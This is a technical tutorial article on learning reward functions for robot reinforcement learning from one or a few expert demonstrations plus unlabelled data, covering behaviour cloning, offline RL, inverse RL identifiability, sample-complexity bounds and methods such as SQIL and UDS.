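# Learning reward functions from few demonstrations and observation-only data

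## The problem: an expert to copy, no rewards, and little data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For a kitchen robot, an engineer must write a formula that measures how well the job was done. This is difficult, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that an agent can exploit a badly chosen formula in ways its designer never wanted. People can often show a task more easily than they can specify it, so another approach is to infer a reward from a recording of somebody doing the task well, then use that reward to train the machine.

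Suppose a laboratory wants a robot arm to put a mug on a shelf. An operator has successfully guided the arm through the task once, in a recording that lasts ten seconds. The laboratory also has thousands of other recordings from the same arm. They show attempts by half-trained controllers, attempts at other chores, and a lot of aimless movement. Some end with the mug on the shelf, but most don't, and nobody has labeled which ones do.

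### States, actions and returns

At each tick of the clock the arm is in a *state* $s$, here its joint angles and velocities together with the position of the mug. It takes an *action* $a$, a set of motor torques, and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which the agent does not know. One such step $(s,a,s')$ is a *transition*; a run of them from start to finish is a *trajectory*. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the agent's rule of conduct, a probability for each action in each state. A reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number $r_t$ to step $t$, and the *return* adds these numbers up over the $T$ steps of the task (its *horizon*):

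$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t .$$

The *discount* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward matters, and at $\gamma=1$ all rewards count equally. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives 199 steps from now counts as about 0.135. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Most algorithms do this by estimating an *action value* $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

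The laboratory has recorded states and actions for the arm, but no rewards $r_t$. Its data consist of a few *expert demonstrations*, often only one, and a large set of *unlabelled data*, which contains states and actions of mixed quality without rewards.

### Copying the expert, and why small errors grow

The obvious way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Behaviour cloning does this with supervised learning. The states are the inputs, the expert's actions are the targets, and training minimises the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the recorded pairs (or the squared error, when actions are continuous). It needs no rewards and no further interaction with the robot.

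Trouble starts when the clone drives the arm. Supervised learning assumes that the inputs at test time resemble those in training, but here each action helps to determine the next input. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of the recorded path, the policy must act in a state that the demonstration does not contain. Its next error is then likelier, and probably larger. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as

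$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon ,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, $\hat\pi$ is the clone, $\pi^*$ the expert, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the clone errs in a state the expert visits. A rough argument gives the square. At each of $T$ steps the clone has a chance $\varepsilon$ of leaving the path, and once off it may pay the full cost at every remaining step, so the expected damage is about $\varepsilon\,(T+(T-1)+\dots+1)$, or roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$. Suppose the mug task takes 200 steps and the clone errs once in a thousand. If errors did not compound, that would mean 0.2 mistakes per run; the bound allows 40. This is a worst case, though a real one, since problems exist in which the loss does grow quadratically.

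With one demonstration, $\varepsilon$ is uncertain too, because the 200 recorded pairs all lie along a single path from a single mug position and provide little information about the error rate when the mug starts elsewhere. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which runs the clone, asks the expert for the right action in each state the clone reached, adds the answers to the training set and repeats. Where the expert can recover from a slip within a few steps, this reduces the growth in mistakes to roughly linear in $T$. But DAgger requires an expert who can still answer, and the arm's operator is no longer available.

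The problem is worse when actions are continuous, as motor torques are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems in which disturbances die out exponentially fast by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even under these favourable conditions, a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in execution can exceed its error on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The proof constructs two possible cases that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but a policy that imitates the expert well enough makes the system unstable in one of them. In the accompanying simulation, sending no control signal eventually beat every learned policy.

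Their result covers any algorithm that learns from expert data alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction, so switching from cloning to learning rewards does not by itself avoid the problem. More elaborate policies can help, such as diffusion policies (which generate actions by gradually removing noise) or policies that commit to several actions at a time. Expert data that cover the states widely can also help, but a single trajectory does not provide that coverage. The proof also depends on the imitator not knowing the dynamics, and thousands of unscored attempts record how the arm and the mug move. This is a decent reason to expect the unlabelled data to help, though they may not cover the right states.

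### Labelling first, training afterwards

Cloning the unlabelled data would reproduce the failures along with the successes, so using the data well requires a way to tell good steps from bad. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so, then trains a policy on that reward. The survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that the inference has no unique answer, because many rewards explain the same behaviour.

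Much recent work follows a simpler two-stage recipe, which *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2026) sets out in general form. The first stage, *reward labelling*, computes a substitute reward $\hat r_t$ for each step of every unlabelled trajectory by comparing that step with the demonstration, for instance by giving a higher reward to states close to an expert state. Dong and colleagues then squash these rewards with an exponential function and rescale them using statistics of the whole dataset. In the second stage, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the *learner*, trains on the labelled trajectories $(s_0,a_0,\hat r_0,s_1,a_1,\hat r_1,\dots)$ as if the rewards had come from the task.

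The advantage over cloning is that a learner can combine pieces of different attempts. One old attempt may show the arm grasping the mug and then dropping it; another may start with the mug in mid-air and end at the shelf. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calls this *stitching*. From one trajectory that runs from A to B and another from B to C, a learner can assemble a route from A to C that nobody recorded. Rewards make this possible because the value of reaching the shelf can pass back to the grasp through the state the two attempts share.

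Separating reward labelling from learning lets researchers change the labelling rule and keep the learner, or the reverse. It also makes results harder to interpret, because a good final score may be due more to one stage than the other. The usual check is to train the same learner on the benchmark's own rewards. Researchers call this comparison the oracle, but *true-reward baseline* is a less misleading name because it doesn't always give the best score.

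### Offline learners and their pessimism

The second stage can run in two settings. In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts in its environment during training, and the labelling rule scores new experience as it comes in. In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed, and the arm does not move until training is over. Offline training suits the laboratory with its archive of old attempts, and it avoids broken dishes during training. However, the agent can't correct its value estimates by trying an action and seeing what happens.

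The difficulty sits in the standard update. Q-learning, the textbook method, moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum ranges over all actions, including those that never occur in the data. Suppose that in some state $s'$ the gripper holds the mug and the dataset contains only slow lifts. The neural network's value for a violent jerk is then a guess, and some such guesses will be too high. The maximum selects these overestimates, and the update passes the error back to earlier states. An online agent would try the jerk, drop the mug and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't try it, so the error goes uncorrected. Fu and colleagues point out that strong algorithms designed for online use can produce diverging action values even when the data consists of expert trajectories.

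Offline learners are therefore designed to be *pessimistic* about actions absent from the data. Some lower the estimated value of such actions. Others penalise the policy for straying from the recorded behaviour. TD3+BC does this with a behaviour-cloning term, and ReBRAC, a stronger related method, can also apply a penalty to the value estimates. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the most common learner in this literature, never evaluates unseen actions in its updates. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, methods that constrain the policy to the dataset coped well with narrow and biased data. However, a learner kept close to bad data may continue to perform badly. Part of a policy's good behaviour can also come from the dataset whatever the reward, which makes it harder to tell how much the reward labels contributed.

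### Why actions go missing and demonstrations stay few

In the mug example, the operator moved the arm by hand, so the robot could log both its joint angles and the torques. Many recordings contain less. Video shows where things went but not the forces that moved them. Motion capture tracks the positions of a person's limbs, but a person has no motor commands to log. A recording of states or images without actions is called an *observation-only demonstration*.

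Sometimes the expert's actions are recorded, but the learner cannot use them because its body is different. A human hand and a two-fingered gripper, for example, have no commands in common. Even with similar machines, as Burnwal and colleagues observe, a robot with a low speed limit cannot copy a fast one action for action, and two robots of the same make can differ in battery charge, mechanical faults or floor friction. Behaviour cloning must have actions to predict, so it cannot directly use a demonstration that contains only observations. A labelling rule that compares only states can still use such a demonstration, because the unlabelled data supply the actions.

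Demonstrations are scarce because each one takes an expert's time and access to the equipment, and each new task needs its own. Burnwal and colleagues note that ample demonstrations would make cloning less fragile, but that collecting them is expensive. Adroit, a set of simulated hand tasks, has 25 human demonstrations per task, and much of the work on reward labelling assumes just one.

### The benchmarks and how to read their scores

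Most of the evidence on these methods comes from simulation, especially from D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. These datasets include rewards, so Dong and colleagues follow earlier work to imitate the laboratory situation. They take the trajectory with the highest return in each dataset as the single demonstration, then delete the rewards from everything else. They use 23 datasets from three groups.

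The nine *locomotion* datasets involve three simulated bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, that must run forwards. According to *MOORL* (2025), the true reward depends on forward velocity, with a penalty for large control inputs. Each body has three datasets. "Medium" contains a million steps from an agent whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains all the steps that agent stored while training to that level, about 200,000 for Hopper and 100,000 for each of the other two bodies. "Medium-expert" contains two million steps, half of them from an expert.

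*AntMaze* puts a four-legged robot in a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A planner generated the data by steering the robot from waypoint to waypoint, often towards places other than the test goal, so doing well on the six datasets depends more on stitching together parts of different runs than on copying whole ones. *Adroit* is a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that must twirl a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball. It has eight datasets, two per task. One contains human recordings, and the other, called "cloned", is half those recordings and half runs of a policy trained to imitate them. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) puts the pen data at 70 to 90 points on the scale explained below and the door and hammer data under 10, and attributes the failure of most algorithms on door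 and hammer to this gap in data quality. Most of an Adroit total comes from the pen task. When Dong and colleagues trained IQL on the true rewards, the two pen datasets contributed about 141 of its 148 points.

Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, comes closest to the example of the mug and the shelf. Dong and colleagues use nine of its tasks for online training, with two demonstrations and no other data, and report the percentage of successful runs. The true-reward baseline does not set an upper limit on performance here. The task reward is sparse, and DrQ-v2, the learner trained on it, scored zero on four of the nine tasks, presumably because it rarely or never had a success to learn from.

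D4RL results use a *normalised score*:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{average return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}} .$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists HalfCheetah reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert, so a policy with an average return of 5,000 scores about 42.5. In locomotion, 100 is the level of one particular trained agent, which other policies can beat. For example, IQL with true rewards reaches 111 on the medium-expert data for Walker2d. In AntMaze, 100 means reaching the goal every time.

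Papers often add up the nine locomotion scores, so the nominal expert total is 900. That total is an unrealistic target for these datasets because most of them contain mediocre behaviour. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, IQL trained on the true rewards totals 709.1 and ReBRAC 796.2. A labelling method that totals 700 is therefore close to its true-reward baseline if it uses IQL, but almost 100 points below it if it uses ReBRAC.

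## What a few demonstrations can and cannot reveal about a reward

Infinitely many reward functions fit the recording of the arm putting a mug on a shelf, and a thousand more recordings of the same task would still leave infinitely many. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this observation to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, which formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate expect that the ambiguity can't be eliminated, since people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. A labelling rule must still output one number per step, so its designer chooses one of these rewards, knowingly or not.

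### Changing the reward without changing the best behaviour

If the reward is 0 at every step, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A constant reward of 0.3 per step also makes every policy optimal if all runs last equally long. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, such as 5, multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy doesn't change.

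A less obvious change is *potential-based shaping*, which pays the agent a bonus for entering certain states and takes it back when the agent leaves. Choose any function $\Phi$, the potential, that gives each state a number, and replace the reward with

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, each return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent does not control its starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

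We can check this with three states. In A the gripper is empty, in B it holds the mug, and in C the mug is on the shelf and the task is over. The arm can grasp the mug and then place it, or it can push the mug straight onto the shelf. Let $\gamma=0.9$, $\Phi(A)=3$, $\Phi(B)=20$ and $\Phi(C)=0$.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (A to B) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15 |
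| Place (B to C) | 2 | 2 + 0 − 20 = −18 |
| Push (A to C) | 1 | 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 |

Under the original reward, grasping and placing returns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and pushing returns 1. Under the shaped reward, grasping and placing returns 15 − 0.9 × 18 = −1.2, and pushing returns −2. Both returns have dropped by 3, so grasping and placing is still better by 0.8. But someone who read the shaped rewards as the operator's preferences would conclude that the operator wants the mug held and kept off the shelf.

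This does no harm as long as nothing else changes. But suppose the laboratory keeps the shaped numbers and trains with $\gamma=1$. Grasping and placing now returns −3 against −2 for pushing, so the robot pushes, although the original reward still favours grasping by 2 to 1. Or suppose the mug becomes slippery, so that every grasp fails and leaves the arm in A. A table that pays 15 for the action "grasp" in state A will pay it at every failed attempt, and the robot will paw at the mug forever. (The shaping formula, applied to the new outcome, would pay −0.3.)

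### The feasible reward set

Since no single answer is available, a line of theoretical work tries to describe all of them. Write $J^{\pi}(r)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $J^*(r)$ for the highest return any policy can get. (In the bound on cloning, $J$ was a cost.) The *feasible reward set* contains every reward for which the expert's policy does as well as possible:

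$$\mathcal R=\{\,r : J^{\pi^E}(r)=J^*(r)\,\}.$$

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter version, in which the expert must be optimal from every state at every stage and rewards lie between −1 and 1. They build on an earlier lemma that writes out every member of the set. At stage $h$ of the task,

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1[\pi^E_h(a\mid s)=0].$$

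The formula gives a feasible reward for any numbers $V_h(s)$ that are zero after the last stage and any nonnegative penalties $A_h(s,a)$ on actions the expert never takes in that state, as long as the reward stays within the bounds. Every feasible reward arises in this way. The indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ removes the penalty for the expert's own actions. The terms in $V$ are shaping again, with $\Phi=-V$ and no discount. So the expert's behaviour determines only which actions may have a penalty, and the size of each penalty is unknown and can be zero.

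Practical algorithms add a criterion for choosing one reward from those that fit the demonstrations. Maximum-margin methods choose a reward under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. Maximum-entropy methods assume the expert acts somewhat randomly and choose a reward that makes the recorded behaviour likely.

An expert whose choices are partly random reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. Suppose an operator chooses between two grips, each with a probability proportional to $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ sets how sharply she prefers the better grip. If she uses one grip in nine recordings out of ten, the two rewards differ by $\ln 9/\eta$, or about 2.2 for $\eta=1$. This rules out the zero reward, under which she would use both grips equally often. But the size of the difference depends on $\eta$, which the laboratory must already know, and estimating how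 often she uses each grip takes more than one recording.

The inference also depends on an accurate model of the expert. An operator who carries the mug slowly may care about the mug, or she may be new to the controls. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume people discount the future exponentially and are neutral to risk, while behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better and that they are often sensitive to risk. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the expert led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate one led to smaller errors.

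Imperfect demonstrators can still narrow the set of possible rewards if we know how imperfect they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared bound $\epsilon$ on how far the behaviour falls short of the optimum, and keep only the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set. The set is certain to shrink if the bounds are true and $\epsilon$ is smaller than the new demonstrator's (discounted) share of time on previously unvisited state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if 200 pairs have been visited and the new demonstrator spends half the time on new ones, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.0025. This threshold is less extreme than it looks, because they scale rewards so that the values of all state-action pairs add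 up to 1.

This scaling excludes the zero reward and fixes the units, but a constant reward still passes every test, so Kim and colleagues add criteria for choosing a useful reward from the set. The laboratory's archive of old attempts can't narrow the set in this way, because nobody has put a bound on how bad each attempt was, and an attempt without a bound excludes no rewards.

### When the object moves

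Some rewards that agree on every recorded step differ in what they ask for. Put a gripper on a straight rail, with its position $x$ in metres, and place an object at $x=1$. The single demonstration starts at $x=0$, moves right and stops at the object. Here are two rewards that explain it, with $o$ for the position of the object:

$$r_{\text{place}}=-|x-1|,\qquad r_{\text{object}}=-|x-o|.$$

The object stays at $o=1$ throughout the recording, so the two rewards are equal at every step and no analysis of the recording can distinguish them. If somebody then moves the object to $x=2$, a robot trained on the place reward still stops at $x=1$, a metre short of the object, while one trained on the object reward drives on to $x=2$.

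One recording with the object at $x=2$ is enough to distinguish the place reward from the object reward. If the operator drives to 2, the place reward is wrong, and if she stops at 1, the object reward is wrong. Repeating the first demonstration won't distinguish them, and neither will starting from $x=3$ or $x=-1$ with the object in its original position, because the same path is optimal under both rewards. Even after the new recording, stranger rewards could still fit the data, such as one for going to the object only when it lies to the left of $x=2.5$. To rule those out, the laboratory would have to move the object again.

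Many labelling rules reward closeness to the recording, and such a rule can build in the place reading, in which the goal is a fixed position, without anyone choosing it. Suppose the state is the pair $(x,o)$ and the reward is minus the distance to the last recorded state, $(1,1)$. With the object at 2, a gripper that waits at $x=1$ is in state $(1,2)$, at a distance of 1. A gripper that has reached the object is in state $(2,2)$, at a distance of about 1.41, so it earns less. (The distance to the nearest recorded state gives the same two numbers.) If the designer had described the state by the gap $x-o$ instead, the last recorded state would be 0, and the same rule would send the gripper to the object. The demonstration is the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the choice of coordinates, which usually gets much less attention than the choice of algorithm.

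*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes theoretically how much variation between experts is enough for a learned reward to transfer. The experts share a reward but act under different transition probabilities. If there are at least two experts and their transition probabilities differ sufficiently, the learned reward can transfer to any transition probabilities. With one expert, the paper's guarantee covers only small changes in these probabilities.

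In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the world in which the expert demonstrates next. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's starting position, weight or friction. In their framework, demonstrations in one world leave certain directions of the reward undetermined, however many the learner collects. These directions come from shaping and from states that no policy can reach in that world. In the rail example, no policy can reach a state with the object at 2 when the object is fixed at 1, so the reward there can be anything.

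Their algorithm first goes through the available worlds in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each demonstration in the world that should add the most information about the directions where earlier demonstrations are least informative. The error from transferring the reward between the available worlds then falls roughly as $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of worlds. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines for an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an expert whose degree of randomness the learner knows. Like DAgger, the method requires an expert who can provide new demonstrations on request.

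### How many samples the feasible set takes

Even if nothing moves, the learner has to know where actions lead before it can work out the feasible set, because the recipe above contains the transition probabilities $p_h$. Metelli and colleagues prove that, for some problems, any algorithm that reliably estimates the set needs a number of samples of order at least

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S\right).$$

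Here $H$ is the horizon, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must return an estimated set of rewards close to the true set, meaning that for every reward in each set, the other contains a reward that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ at every state, action and stage.

A sample is one call to a *generative model*. The learner names any state, action and stage and receives one randomly drawn next state, as though it could place the arm and the mug anywhere before each trial. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the theorem's constants give about 7 million samples in the worst case. Doubling the number of states, $S$, raises this to about 26 million, because the count grows almost as $S^2$.

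The proof shows why knowledge of the world matters for inferring a reward. In one of its constructions, every action in some state leads to a left or a right outcome with equal probability, except for one action that the expert never takes, which makes the left outcome slightly more likely. If the expert is optimal, a reward that strongly favours the left outcome is feasible only if that action also carries a penalty. To identify the set of feasible rewards correctly, the learner must find this action among $A$ candidates, and a small difference in probability takes many samples to detect.

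Metelli and colleagues also show that sampling every state, action and stage equally often matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$ in both results.

The main theorem assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, and its bound counts only samples of the world, not demonstrations. The bound applies to the hardest problems in a class with finitely many states, and a particular task may be far easier. The mug problem falls outside that class because the arm's joint angles are continuous. The guarantee is also for learning the entire set of rewards. Metelli and colleagues leave open what it implies for an algorithm that selects a single reward by some criterion, which is the usual practice.

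### Data that cover only part of the world

The laboratory can't press the button in any state it likes. It has only its recordings, which may not show what happens when the gripper throws the mug. Suppose a candidate reward gives 1 for every step that the mug spends on the shelf. If a thrown mug lands there safely, throwing gets it there sooner than the operator's careful carry, so the carry wasn't optimal and the candidate isn't feasible. If throwing breaks the mug, the candidate may well be feasible. Even infinitely many recordings of the same kind wouldn't show which is true.

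Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that the feasible set is unlearnable under such partial coverage and propose two learnable sets instead. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in every world consistent with the data, and the outer set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in at least one such world. The true feasible set lies between them, and no tighter pair is learnable from the same data. The reward for shelf time is only in the outer set. Adding a large enough penalty for throwing puts it in the inner set, because the expert is then optimal however a throw turns out.

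This penalty follows the same logic as the pessimism of offline learners. One of the paper's two algorithms, PIRLO, widens the range of environments it considers to allow for sampling error. With high probability, every reward in its inner set is then feasible, and its outer set contains every feasible reward. The algorithms can check in a reasonable time whether a given reward belongs to either set, but they can't list the members because there are infinitely many.

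A reward that gives 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others makes the expert optimal in any environment. Lazzati and colleagues mention it to show that data on the expert's actions always allow at least one reward that is certain to be feasible, meaning that it makes the expert optimal. But feasibility is a weak requirement. In the states the expert visited, this reward contains only the expert's actions, so a policy trained on it learns about as much there as one trained to imitate the expert directly.

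The learner must see the expert at least once in every state the expert ever visits, so the number of expert demonstrations needed depends on the rarest of those states, not on the desired accuracy. If the mug starts in an awkward corner once in a hundred runs, it takes about 300 demonstrations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that case. A single recording is enough only if every run starts and unfolds in the same way. The paper also contains a negative result for the case where all the data come from a deterministic expert. A laboratory with an archive of other behaviour is better off, because the archive records what happens after some of the actions the expert rejected.

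### Scoring one reward at a time

Feasibility is a yes-or-no test, and in large problems it is far too sensitive. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli show this in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) and at greater length in *Reward Compatibility* (2025). Their example is a one-step task with two actions and $S$ possible starting states. The reward must be some number $\theta$ for the first action, the same in every state, and 0 for the second. If the expert always takes the first action, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only $\theta=0$ is feasible. One unusual choice therefore eliminates nearly the whole set, and a learner that hasn't checked all $S$ states can't know whether the expert makes such a choice. A robot arm has a practically unlimited number of states, so a learner can't check them all.

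Their alternative is to measure how badly a given reward fits:

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=J^*(r)-J^{\pi^E}(r).$$

This is the return the expert would give up if $r$ were the true reward. A value of 0 means that $r$ is feasible, and larger values mean a worse fit. In the task with one unusual choice and equally likely starting states, the value for the reward $\theta=1$ is $1/S$. With $S = 10{,}000$ states, that is 0.0001, so a learner that overlooked the unusual choice has almost no error by this measure.

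The 2025 paper illustrates the score with a person who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and chooses the muffin. The feasible set excludes both a reward that assigns these foods 0.99, 1 and 0 and one that assigns them 0, 1 and 0. The compatibility score distinguishes the two: it is 0.01 for the first, which makes the muffin almost the best choice, and 1 for the second. Swapping the values of cake and soup in the first reward leaves the score at 0.01, as it should, because choosing the muffin doesn't show whether the person prefers cake or soup.

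The algorithm, CATY-IRL, works in two phases. In the first, the learner explores without a reward and collects enough data to plan well for any reward it is given later. In the second, it receives a candidate reward. It estimates $J^{\pi^E}(r)$ by averaging the total reward across the expert demonstrations, and estimates $J^*(r)$ by planning with the exploration data. It then subtracts the first estimate from the second and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a threshold. A threshold above zero admits some infeasible rewards but lets the algorithm use fewer samples. If the expert is known to be imperfect, the algorithm instead checks whether the difference falls near a stated range.

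With finitely many states and no further structure, the exploration takes on the order of $H^3SA\,(S+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which the 2024 paper shows to be the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Estimating the feasible set takes about as many. When the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of $d$ known features, the exploration takes on the order of $H^5d\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which does not depend on $S$. Estimating the feasible set under the same assumption still takes at least $S$ queries to the expert, unless the expert's policy is already known.

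The guarantees are weaker for fixed datasets. The offline version covers only problems with finitely many states and no features, and it needs more data as the rarest state-action pair in the dataset becomes rarer. With one demonstration, $J^{\pi^E}(r)$ is estimated from a single run, whose return may be higher than the expert's average. The score also leaves the reward ambiguous, since the zero reward gets a perfect score of 0.

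### Small average errors and large losses

Even if the laboratory knows which reward it wants and trains a neural network that predicts it accurately on the archive, the policy trained on that network can still be bad. For example, suppose that in a single decision, placing the mug is worth 0.8 and throwing it is worth 0. The network correctly predicts 0.8 for placing but predicts 1 for throwing. If throws make up one in a thousand of the recorded actions, the network's average error on the archive is only 0.001, which would look excellent in a test. But the best policy under the predicted reward throws the mug every time and earns 0 instead of 0.8.

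Maximisation leads the learner to wherever the predicted reward is too high, as it does with overestimated action values in offline learning. But this error is in the reward itself, and a perfect learner would be affected most. IQL avoids evaluating unseen actions, which doesn't by itself exclude the throw, because the archive contains throws. TD3+BC's cloning term would discourage the throw because it is rare, but it would discourage a rare good action just as much.

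Two results put limits on the damage. Metelli and colleagues show that if the reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ at every state, action and stage, the resulting policy loses at most an amount proportional to $H\epsilon$. For a task of 200 steps and an error of 0.01, this is on the order of 2, out of a return that could be as high as 200. The condition is demanding, since it has to hold in places where there may be no data. Lazzati and colleagues' *Offline Inverse RL* has a bound that starts from the average error instead. Relative to the size of the rewards, the loss is at most

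$$\frac{2\,d}{\rho_{\min}},$$

where $d$ is the average error on the archive plus the largest error outside its coverage, added up over the stages, and $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state-action pair that the archive's policy visits. In the example both are 0.001, so the bound is 2 and excludes nothing. This is an upper limit, and many learned rewards will do much better. But it suggests what to ask of a reported prediction error, namely how rare the rarest relevant behaviour in the test data was.

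How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two purposes. If the aim is to find out what a person wants, the inferred reward has to capture the person's intentions as faithfully as possible. If the aim is imitation, the reward only has to help the learner imitate. The labelling methods built on one or a few demonstrations serve imitation. Their rewards are surrogates, and a high score is evidence that a surrogate led a particular learner to good behaviour under the test conditions. In D4RL's locomotion tasks, the test uses the same simulated bodies that produced the data. A similar test on the rail, with the object still at $x=1$, would give the place reward and the object reward the same score.

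## Rewards from telling expert data apart from other data

Many reward functions can fit the same demonstration, and a labelling rule selects one of them. The crudest rule gives a reward of 1 to every step the expert recorded and 0 to every other step, whatever the task. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, trained agents using only these rewards. In the video games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents beat both behaviour cloning and a method that learned its reward with a neural network.

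### Ones for the expert, zeros for the agent

SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) works online and needs the expert's actions. Q-learning agents commonly keep a memory of past transitions and train on random samples from it. SQIL puts the demonstration into this memory with a reward of 1 on each transition, adds the agent's own transitions with a reward of 0, and draws half of every training batch from each group. The rest is standard soft Q-learning, which picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$.

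This can work because action values include rewards from beyond the next step. Suppose the gripper has slipped off the recorded path. One action returns it to a recorded state with ten expert steps still to go, and another takes it further away. With $\gamma=0.9$, the ten steps have a total value of $1+0.9+\dots+0.9^9\approx6.5$, so the action that returns to the path has a value of about $0.9\times6.5\approx5.9$ and the other has a value of 0. This difference can guide the gripper back to the path, whereas a clone has no such guidance.

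Reddy and colleagues tested this in a racing game where the expert always started parallel to the track. When the learner's car also started that way, cloning scored 698 and SQIL scored 704, the expert's level. When the car started at a right angle to the track, the clone tended to drive straight into the grass and scored −45, while SQIL scored 375 against the expert's 480. A similar test with a simulated lunar lander shows that the labels are of little use without data on where actions lead. From unfamiliar starting positions, SQIL landed successfully 89 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent without the agent's own transitions and 41 per cent with $\gamma=0$, which makes the agent ignore future rewards.

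The zeros have an odd side effect. As the agent improves, more of its own transitions resemble the expert's, and they still carry a 0. A learner that meets the same step under both labels behaves as if the reward were their average,

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a)+p_A(s,a)},$$

where $p_E$ and $p_A$ are the step's frequencies in the expert's and the agent's data. A step that only the expert takes is worth 1. Once the agent takes it as often as the expert does, it is worth 1/2. Drawing equal halves for each batch stops the agent's growing pile of zeros from pushing this towards 0, and a step that only the agent takes stays at 0, so the expert's behaviour still pays best. Reddy and colleagues found the decay harmless as long as they stopped training once the loss had settled.

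### Zeros for the archive

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) apply constant labels to a fixed dataset in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, UDS (unlabelled data sharing), assumes that a small part of the data has known rewards. It keeps those rewards and gives every other step the lowest reward the task allows, which they set to 0. For the mug, the known rewards might be 1 on the last step of the demonstration and 0 on the steps before it.

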